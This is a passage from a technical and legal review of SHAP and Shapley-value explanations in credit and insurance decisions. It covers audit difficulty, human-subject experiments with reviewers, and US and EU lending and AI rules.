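Outsiders can try to check a lender's explanations by pooling many applicants' decisions and letters, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can take an enormous amount of data if each explanation describes the model's behaviour in a small region around one person. The auditor has to see several people in the same region to test the description, and a region that covers half the range of each of 30 independent, evenly spread features contains only about one person in a billion.

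Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that Shapley values do not describe a definite region, so the theorem does not cover them. But outsiders can check little about Shapley values either, since many different divisions add up to the same score. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor with access to the code can choose the background data, compute the values independently and compare them with the lender's.

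The auditor must also make sure that the code is the version in use. A useful test is to run it on past applications and compare the results with the recorded scores, but this covers only real applicants. The auditor has to inspect the deployed program directly to confirm that it treats hybrids the same way.

### Staying close to real inputs

An auditor can train a classifier to recognise unrealistic hybrids and exclude them from the calculation. In the tests on 500 points, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* reports that this reduced the share of points where the second model's X2 ranked first from more than half to about 10%. The restriction also introduced errors for f(X) = X1, ranking the unused X2 first for 4% of points. Restricting the calculation to a narrower region protects better against unusual model behaviour, but moves the result further from the ordinary marginal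 attribution. The auditor has to choose the region, so its boundary is another setting to fix in advance.

Conditional attribution goes further and averages scores only over inputs that occur, so changing the model elsewhere has no effect on it. But it can still credit a proxy the model ignores. For f(X) = X1, the conditional attribution to X2 is larger in absolute value than the attribution to X1 whenever x1 lies between 0 and ρx2. With Gaussian inputs and a positive correlation, the share of people for whom this happens is

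arcsin(ρ) / π

This is 32% at a correlation of 0.85, consistent with the "more than 30%" observed in the 500-point test. It rises to 36% at 0.9 and approaches 50% as the correlation nears 1. A regulator checking whether a lender had removed neighbourhood wealth from its model would therefore get many false alarms.

Conditional values are also less secure where data are sparse. For an applicant with rare characteristics, the conditional average covers only a few similar people, so changing how the model treats them can shift it substantially. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that changing a model only in low-density regions can alter conditional values without any fixed limit.

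The auditor must also estimate these values. Yeh and colleagues estimated them on census data with a second model that predicts the original model's output from any subset of the features. Two versions of this second model had nearly identical validation errors, 0.0278 and 0.0277, but the attribution to sex under one was less than half that under the other. Auditors therefore need to train the second model themselves.

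Yeh and colleagues propose multiplying the model's output by the density of the data, so that rare inputs count for little. This resists changes in thin regions, but the result no longer explains the model alone. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives a counterexample with two independent standard Gaussian features and the model

f(X) = exp(X1² / 2)

The density is proportional to exp(−X1²/2 − X2²/2), so X1 cancels out of the product. The method therefore assigns X1 an attribution of zero, even though X1 is the only feature the model uses.

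### Auditing for a specific harm

A regulator who suspects discrimination can choose an audit tool designed to detect it instead of asking for a general explanation. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) tested this idea in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They trained boosted trees on the credit records of more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 features, and simulated a regulator who sees only a short summary of the scoring model. The lender could choose any model whose summary met the regulator's requirements.

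Without regulation, the lender would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the summary used the variables that best described the scores overall, and to nearly zero when it used the variables most closely related to differences between the groups. Requiring a simple, transparent model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

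Blattner and colleagues used regressions on a few variables as their summaries, not SHAP values, so the experiment does not measure how well a SHAP audit would work. But a list of the largest SHAP values is closer to their general summary than to their targeted one, because it ranks features by their contribution to the score, not to the gap between groups.

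## Experiments with people who review decisions using attributions

An attribution helps oversight only if the person who reads it decides better than they would with the prediction alone. A loan officer might use SHAP values to decide whether to override a refusal, or a fraud analyst to decide whether to block a payment. Researchers have tested this with fraud analysts, students, doctors and data scientists. In the experiments described here, SHAP values never clearly improved people's decisions, although they sometimes made people more confident.

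### What the experiments measure

Several outcomes in these experiments are easy to confuse. Trust is the confidence people report in a model, an explanation or their own decision. Agreement is how often their decisions match the model's recommendations. Accuracy is how often the final decision is correct. Error detection can mean catching a single wrong prediction or noticing that the whole model is faulty.

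Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and three people review its decisions.

| Reviewer's behaviour | Agreement with model | Accuracy | Model errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 80% | 0 of 20 |
| Overrides 15 wrong and 5 right decisions | 80% | 90% | 15 of 20 |
| Overrides 20 decisions at random | 80% | 68% | 4 of 20 |

If an explanation led every reviewer to accept every model decision, the careful reviewer's accuracy would fall by ten points and the random reviewer's would rise by twelve. Greater agreement with the model is therefore not evidence of better oversight unless we also know how often the model was wrong and what reviewers did in those cases.

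### Fraud analysts with and without SHAP

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer, all of which the retailer's model had been uncertain about. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six largest contributions according to one of three attribution methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter).

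A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic design (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022).

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
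| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |

In the 2021 experiment, analysts seemed to lose accuracy when they saw the score and regain most of it when SHAP was added. But the 8.7-point gain from adding SHAP was not statistically significant. With 200 cases in one arm and 300 in the other, its 95% interval runs from about zero to 18 points. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the difference.

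Jesus and colleagues selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the payments that analysts normally review. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the normal rate, included 500 payments in each arm, and let the analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. This time, the score improved accuracy, but adding SHAP did not improve it further.

Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate, since an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated the revenue lost through wrong decisions. They assumed that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the payment's value. They put the cost of blocking a legitimate payment at 0.8 times its value, assuming a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose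 future purchases are worth three times the payment. By this measure, the analysts lost 8.9% of the possible revenue with the score alone and 9.7% with SHAP, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so this difference doesn't establish that SHAP made them worse at finding fraud. SHAP did slow them down by 16 seconds per case. About six of those 16 seconds arose because the analysts passed cases to a senior colleague slightly more often with SHAP, and each referral added a ten-minute penalty to the recorded time.

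In two further arms, the explanations were randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the card number. The analysts rated this information much worse, yet they lost about as much revenue as with SHAP (9.0% and 9.7%). This suggests that they could recognise a bad explanation but found little they could use in a good one. Order may again have mattered, because SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the two false ones were the last. By then, they may have learned to ignore explanations altogether.

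The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. Only the increase with LIME was statistically significant, but the analysts rated the information as high quality in 64% of cases with SHAP, compared with 54% with the score alone. A survey of their opinions would have favoured the explanations, although their decisions were no better.

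Both experiments included an arm with the score alone, which is essential for judging an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Lundberg and others lacked this arm. In that study, a system with SHAP explanations helped five anaesthetists foresee dangerously low blood oxygen, but the benefit may have come entirely from the predictions.

### Students judging alerts

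Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, directly tested whether reviewers can catch a model's false alarms. They gave people only cases that the model had flagged and asked which flags were correct. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether people in census data earned more than $50,000, as the model had predicted. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well.

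In a study by Weerts and colleagues, participants' accuracy was 59% before they saw the SHAP values and 61% afterwards. The researchers had decided to treat differences below five points as negligible, and their test ruled out a larger one. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find an effect. But people who have just answered a question may be reluctant to change their answer, which would make SHAP look less influential than it is.

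A second experiment avoided this problem. It had 57 participants, mainly graduate students in computing, and each saw half of the cases with SHAP and half without. The model used 13 features to predict whether school pupils would pass mathematics. The estimated effect of SHAP on accuracy was again close to zero, but it was too imprecise to be informative, with a 95% interval that ran from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6.

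SHAP values changed the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants mentioned absences without SHAP values, compared with 11 of 29 when SHAP gave absences a large value. For another pupil, mentions of plans for higher education rose from 1 of 17 participants to 8 of 27. A reviewer's written reasons can therefore follow the attribution even when the decision does not improve. If the top-ranked features in a lender's attributions change between runs, its staff could record different reasons, and an auditor might mistake those reasons for independent judgments.

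### Eight Shapley values for the same task

Most experiments test only one version of SHAP. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions, including conditional and marginal attribution, with a control arm that had no explanation. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews using data on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Each screen showed the model's score, the case's data and, except in the control arm, the four largest attributions with a short written reason for each. The researchers changed the value function but kept the layout the same.

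They reported the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the explanation did not change the odds of a correct decision or of a higher confidence rating.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Leading feature matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 82% |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 53% |

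None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects large enough to matter. If reviewers were right 70% of the time without an explanation, the 95% interval for their accuracy with conditional attribution would run from 61% to 77%.

Confidence depended more on the value function. Conditional and counterfactual attributions both clearly raised it, while marginal attribution had little effect. Counterfactual attribution compares the case with altered versions that would get a different prediction. The ratio between the conditional and marginal effects is about 1.4, at the edge of statistical significance. A lender's choice of value function may therefore affect how confident its reviewers feel, but there is no sign that it affects how often they are right.

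The accuracy figures in the last column of the table make this more worrying. To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to approximate each kind of Shapley value, then compared its output with a slower, more precise calculation. The two agreed on the most important feature in only 63% of cases for conditional attribution and 53% for the counterfactual version. These were the least accurate of the eight approximations, and they raised confidence the most. The researchers did not deliberately vary accuracy, so the errors may not have caused the increase in confidence, but they evidently did not prevent it.

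Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. That is plausible but goes beyond their results, which do not include how often reviewers followed the model when it was wrong. Reviewers were much less accurate when the score was further from the truth. This could mean that they followed bad scores, or that the cases the model scored badly were also hard for people.

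They also tested whether common technical measures of explanation quality predict what people think of an explanation. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence.

### Doctors who follow the advice

Medical studies often measure whether doctors accept a system's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), the participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had all prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about patient vignettes before and after seeing a system's recommendation, which came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a written clinical explanation.

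The researchers measured how far the doctors moved towards the advice, where 0 means a doctor kept the original decision and 1 means the doctor adopted the advice completely. Among senior doctors, the average was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP added and 0.73 with both SHAP and the written explanation added. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and then to 0.73. Trust and satisfaction also rose.

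These effects are large, but they are effects on agreement with the system's advice. Suppose a doctor would order two units of blood and the system advises four. A doctor who moves 0.34 of the way orders 2.68 units, and one who moves 0.73 of the way orders 3.46. If the patient needs four, the written explanation brings the order closer to the right amount. If the patient needs two, it more than doubles the excess. An explanation that supported oversight would move doctors towards good advice and away from bad advice. An average over all advice can't show whether this happens.

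Some evidence suggests that doctors also follow explained advice when it is bad. In a thesis on whether to admit COVID-19 patients to hospital, Orlowska reports that clinicians complied with 86% of the explained recommendations, although only half of the predictions were correct. Even if they followed every correct recommendation, they must also have followed 72% of the wrong ones. This evidence is limited, and it doesn't show that the explanations caused the compliance.

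People may also trust an explanation because of how it is presented. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, another attribution method, among members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But when the researchers took the format into account, the only difference left was between Occlusion-1 in text and SHAP in charts, so participants may have preferred the text rather than the method.

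Plausibility can have a similar influence. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists described SHAP as a good quick overview and wanted other explanations for predictions that seemed uncertain. One specialist would ask for more explanation if SHAP "isn't immediately convincing". A doctor who works this way would look closely at an odd attribution but might accept a wrong one that looked reasonable.

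### Noticing a faulty model

Data scientists check models before anyone uses them, so they have the best chance of finding a fault that affects many decisions. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in census data and asked 11 data scientists to examine a model trained on that data. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it can be read directly from its plots.

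The researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. The data also recorded education in two equivalent columns, which split its importance between them, but only three participants noticed. Participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate test on age, found that it matched the plot and concluded, "All's good!" The test and the plot were based on the same corrupted data. Nobody worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether SHAP helped or hindered the search.

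Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them false explanations. The researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, but did not change the model. People who saw the false plots had less confidence in the model but not significantly less in the explanations, so they apparently blamed the model for a fault in the explanation. They were also no less willing to deploy the model, and few people in any group voiced suspicions. About two thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use.

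Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 data scientists, likewise found that experts used such tools more cautiously than novices. But only 5.6% of the survey participants could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. Most people who check attributions in practice may therefore be unable to tell a conditional value from a marginal one or judge which one answers their question.

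### A test of ambiguous attributions

None of these experiments directly tested whether two valid attributions for the same prediction lead reviewers to different decisions. The attributions with random features or rearranged names were wrong, so they could not test this. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues varied the value function, but they reported average accuracy, not whether the decision on a particular case changed. Their reviews cover at most about 800 test cases, so many cases must have had several reviewers. The published data may therefore allow a first estimate of this effect.

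A proper test would give loan officers past applications with known outcomes. Some officers would see only the model's score. The others would also see one of two correctly computed attributions that rank different features highest. Such pairs could come from the repeated explanations that Hwang and colleagues computed for applicants in the German Credit data, or from the conditional and marginal attributions for the same score.

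Officers will sometimes disagree about an application even when they see the same attribution, so the researchers would compare how often two officers disagree when they see different attributions and when they see the same one. If the rates were 30% and 20%, the choice of attribution would be changing decisions. If both were 20%, the ambiguity would matter less for the decisions, though it could still change the reasons in the refusal letter.

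The same officers could look for a banned input, such as neighbourhood wealth. Half would examine the model f(X) = X1, which ignores wealth, and the other half would examine a model that uses it. Conditional attribution credits wealth in both models, so the researchers would need to count false alarms as well as correct detections. Otherwise, an officer who flagged every model would get a perfect score.

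The applications would have to include enough wrong predictions to measure how many the officers catch. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used a suitable mixture when they gave 19 intensive-care doctors both safe and unsafe recommendations. Each arm would need about 385 wrong predictions for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught. If the model is wrong in 15% of cases, each arm would need about 2,600 reviews, roughly five times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues had. The number would be higher still because decisions by the same officer are not independent.

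## What lending, insurance and AI rules ask explanations to establish

Applicants and regulators often ask for an explanation because a law entitles them to one. The main American and European rules on credit models impose duties on lenders, such as giving the reasons for a refusal, but do not prescribe Shapley values or any other attribution method. Whether SHAP is adequate therefore depends on what each rule requires the lender to establish.

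### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. According to the passage reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, the lender's statement of reasons must indicate the principal reason or reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

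The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short. A notice can therefore comply while leaving the applicant unsure whether to raise or lower the factor it names.

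The reasons must also come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an application passes the credit model but a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, so the Shapley values of the model's score would be the wrong explanation. If the score falls in a borderline range and an officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both stages, so the Shapley values would be incomplete. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must disclose the bankruptcy, which the Shapley values would miss altogether if the rule operates outside the model.

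### Two reference groups and two sets of reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

These can produce different results. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors and approves anyone who scores at least 160. People who barely pass tend to have poor payment histories but earn many points for having little debt.

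| Factor | Applicant | Average near pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, near pass mark | Shortfall, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 55 | 100 | −5 | 40 |
| Debt | 40 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 38 | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 130 | 163 | 192 | 33 | 62 |

A lender that uses the first group would give debt as the main reason, followed by length of credit history. Its letter would not mention payment history, because the applicant did slightly better on it than people who barely passed. A lender that uses the second group would list payment history first. Both letters would follow a method that the commentary accepts.

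Because the scorecard adds up points, the shortfalls in the table are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two reference groups are two choices of background data. The regulation leaves that choice open. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but which reasons count as principal depends on the method.

FinRegLab describes lenders that compare refused applicants with approved ones. Approved applicants match neither of the reference groups used in the commentary's two accepted methods, because they include many who scored far above the pass mark. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either accepted method, but it does not define similarity. A lender could compute the reasons for a sample of refusals under its own method and both accepted ones, and report how often the reasons match. An examiner could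 also require the lender to choose its reference group before seeing the results.

### Which Shapley values fit the commentary

The two accepted methods assume that every factor has its own score. In boosted trees, the effect of debt may depend on payment history, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the interaction between the two. The commentary contains no such rule, but it narrows the choice of value function by requiring that the reasons relate only to factors the system actually scored. This favours marginal attribution, because a notice based on conditional attribution could name a factor the system did not score, such as neighbourhood wealth in the model f(X) = X1.

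The same requirement is a reason not to base notices on attributions averaged over several models, since such a notice could name a feature that the deployed model doesn't use. Caraker and colleagues warn that with a single model, the training seed may determine whether a notice names income or debt-to-income ratio as the main reason. The notice is still accurate for the deployed model if it names the feature that model relies on.

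Grouping related features, as Upstart does, complies with the rule only if the reasons remain specific. "Income" may be a fair label for salary and bonus together, but if a group combined income with debt, the applicant would learn little about why the lender refused the loan.

### What the withdrawn circulars change

Two CFPB circulars apply these duties to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give the reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. It also warns that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that a lender can rely on the checklist in the official sample forms only if the reasons it ticks are specific and are the principal reasons for the refusal.

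Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other documents, through its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it will not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. Its reasons included reducing compliance burdens and its plan to cut its enforcement to what statutes require.

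Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawal did not repeal Regulation B or its commentary. But the withdrawal removed the bureau's most direct statement that lenders must be able to check a SHAP explanation, and the bureau is now less likely to enforce that requirement. Private lawsuits are still possible, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court.

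### Discrimination after July 2026

American credit law has changed more on discrimination. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the harm was unintended. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), from the law firm Venable, reports that a final rule removed this theory from Regulation B on 21 July 2026 and that the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

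Lenders can still face disparate-impact liability under other laws. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to concentrate on unequal treatment and discrimination through proxies while continuing disparate-impact analysis, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still provide for this liability. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites new rules in New Jersey and a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender whose AI models could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

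Claims of disparate impact and of intentional discrimination through a proxy require different evidence. Disparate impact concerns outcomes, which a regulator can compare between groups without any attribution. Intentional discrimination depends on why the lender chose a feature, which a Shapley value can't establish because it is the same whatever the lender intended. The lender's records of which features it tried, and how much each added to accuracy, would be better evidence.

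PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in lending. It also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

Some researchers would use variance shares for such reviews. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* suggests that a bank's decisions could count as fair with respect to gender if the expected decision varies negligibly with gender. The paper would apply the same test to combinations such as gender and ethnicity, since a lender could treat women and Black applicants well on average but Black women badly.

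However, a regulator who looks for a large share of variance can miss a large disparity. Suppose that a tenth of applicants belong to a minority, and the lender approves 40% of them and 60% of everyone else. The minority's approval rate is then two thirds of the others'. American hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Yet group membership explains only about 1.5% of the variance in the decisions, partly because the minority is small. If the lender decides from one other feature alone, the Shapley effect of membership is half of that, about 0.7%.

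### Colorado's right to see and correct the data

A Colorado law will soon give some applicants more than a list of reasons. From 1 January 2027, banks in the state must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has now adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

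A complete list of the data is better than an attribution for finding errors. A false entry may rank fifth and be left out of the notice, or other features may offset its effect and hide it. An attribution could still help someone with hundreds of entries decide which to check first. The bank can find out whether a correction matters by entering the right value and running the model again.

### The European judgment on automated credit decisions

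The European Union's most important ruling on explanations of credit decisions is the Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her credit insufficient. She asked how the check had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this one.

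The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty. The court suggested that telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

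Shapley values don't supply that information, but it is easy to give in the scorecard example. The applicant had 130 points and needed 160, so 30 more points for either debt or payment history would have been enough. This holds for any reference group, whereas the Shapley values changed with the group. There are many other correct answers, such as 15 more points for each factor, and a lender could choose one that the applicant can't act on. But anyone with access to the model can check each answer by running it.

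The judgment does not forbid attributions, so a lender could include a list of the most influential factors in its account of its procedure, provided that the account described what the model did. If the lender claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court could therefore obtain what it needs to recompute the lender's explanation, although the applicant could not.

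### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. The provider's instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.

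Neither article applies to credit models yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right has applied since August 2026, because *Article 113*, which sets the dates of application, does not list it among the postponed provisions. But *Article 113* does postpone the provision that classifies credit models as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that its model is not yet legally high-risk and that no one can invoke Article 86 against it before December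 2027.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. For fully automated refusals, the GDPR and the judgment in C-203/22 will probably remain the main basis for explanations. Article 86 should matter more when a loan officer decides with the help of a score. A list of Shapley values would then explain the score but not how much it influenced the officer, who might have followed it without question or given it little weight.

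Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable SHAP rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that a provider must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). But that point concerns circumstances that affect the system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and a model can be accurate and robust even if its explanations change after retraining. Their argument better fits point (iii), which covers circumstances that may create risks to fundamental rights. Unreliable SHAP rankings could create such a risk if people rely on them to look for discrimination.

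Technical standards might settle what counts as an adequate explanation, since systems that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then. Until others follow, providers cannot cite an official standard that endorses a particular value function or background sample. Article 14 is also hard for any tool to satisfy, because the experiments with fraud analysts and students found no clear improvement in decisions when participants could see SHAP values.

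### What supervisors hear about SHAP

Insurance supervisors face similar questions when a company asks them to approve a pricing model. In February 2026, a group within the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together American state regulators, heard a talk on the subject titled *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026). Giving a personal view, Sheh warned the regulators to "watch out for 6' tall babies", meaning hybrids that combine a one-year-old's age with an adult's height.

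Sheh distinguishes explanations that justify a single output from explanations from which people can learn to predict other outputs. SHAP offers only the first kind. A regulator who approves prices for a whole market needs to know how those prices change with age, which requires running the model over a range of ages.

Sheh also asks whether regulators could define what a good or bad SHAP chart looks like, and whether they would change their minds about a chart if they learned it came from a different type of model. A chart can serve as evidence for approval only if someone can describe in advance a chart that would lead to rejection.

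Sheh suggests alternatives such as models that people can read directly and versions of SHAP that use only real cases. He also suggests considering only very high SHAP values, but this is less safe. In the document check described earlier, the largest value belonged to the one feature irrelevant to the decision. Large values can also come from the impossible combinations he warns about.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that techniques such as SHAP can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggests that supervisors could accept a model that is harder to explain if it performs better and the bank controls the risks in other ways. Under that approach, supervisors would consider a SHAP report alongside tests of the model's accuracy and limits on its use.

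### Evidence from use in lending

Public accounts of how lenders use SHAP come mostly from the industry and from FinRegLab. They describe how lenders select the reasons they list in notices, but contain little evidence on whether applicants understand those reasons or manage to act on them.

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University also evaluated tools for explaining credit models, including products from seven companies and open-source methods. Some tools reliably identified features that influenced the models' predictions, but none was best for every task.

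This is encouraging for lenders that need to name real influences on a score, but it does not show that a tool's list is the only correct one. In the scorecard example, debt and payment history both influence the score, so a test that changed the main feature in each letter would support both letters. Such tests can show that a tool names irrelevant features, but not which reference group a lender should use.

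### The quantity each task needs

The table applies these requirements to the main tasks of oversight. "Marginal" and "conditional" refer to attributions for one prediction.

| Task | Quantity it needs | Does a Shapley attribution identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the reasons for a refusal | How far each factor that the deployed model scored lowered the result, compared with a stated reference group | Yes for an additive scorecard, with marginal values and a fixed group. For other models, the answer also depends on a convention for dividing interactions. |
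| Testing whether a model uses a protected trait | The change in the score when only that entry changes | Only in part. A nonzero exact marginal value shows that the model responds to the trait, but a zero does not rule this out. Conditional values can credit a trait that the model ignores. |
| Testing whether a feature acts as a proxy | Its relationship to the trait, its effect on each group's outcomes, and what it adds to accuracy | No. Its attribution combines different influences and cannot reveal the lender's intent. |
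| Guiding recourse | The decision after changes that the applicant could realistically make | No. The lender has to run the model on the changed application and account for other features that would change too. |
| Validating a model | Its accuracy, its response across the range of inputs, and its behaviour after retraining | No. Attributions can suggest which features to test. |
| Reviewing one decision | Whether the data are correct, whether a correction would change the result, and whether the prediction deserves trust in this case | No. Attributions can suggest which entries to check first. |

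## Other ways to share out variance among correlated inputs

A regulator who wants to divide the variance of a lender's scores among the inputs doesn't have to use the Shapley rule. Other rules also produce shares that add up to the whole variance and are never negative, and some of them give nothing to an input that the model ignores.

### Averages over orders of entry

A Shapley effect averages what an input adds to the explained variance across all orders in which the inputs can enter, giving each order equal weight. Any other non-negative weights that add up to one also divide the whole variance into non-negative shares, because the contributions within each order are non-negative and add up to that variance. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call the results random-order allocations. They recall that Shapley described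 equal weights as an assessment based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players".

In the model f(X) = X1, the ignored input X2 adds ρ² to the explained share of variance if it enters first and nothing if it enters second. A rule that gives weight w to the order starting with X2 therefore assigns X2 a share of wρ². At ρ = 0.9 this share can be anywhere from 0 to 0.81, and the Shapley effect is the midpoint, 0.405. Requiring shares to be non-negative and add up to one barely constrains the share of an input the model ignores, so the analyst has to justify the weights in some other way.

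Shapley's uniqueness theorem means that any other weighting violates at least one of the four axioms. Fixed weights that favour X1 violate symmetry. Weights that depend on how much variance each set explains can satisfy symmetry, but they violate additivity.

### LMG and PMVD

Users of linear regression faced this choice long before Shapley effects were named. In 1980 Lindeman, Merenda and Gold published a measure, now called LMG, that averages the increase in R² from adding each predictor over all orders of entry, giving each order equal weight. This is the Shapley rule applied to R². In 2005 Feldman proposed proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), which weights the orders according to the data.

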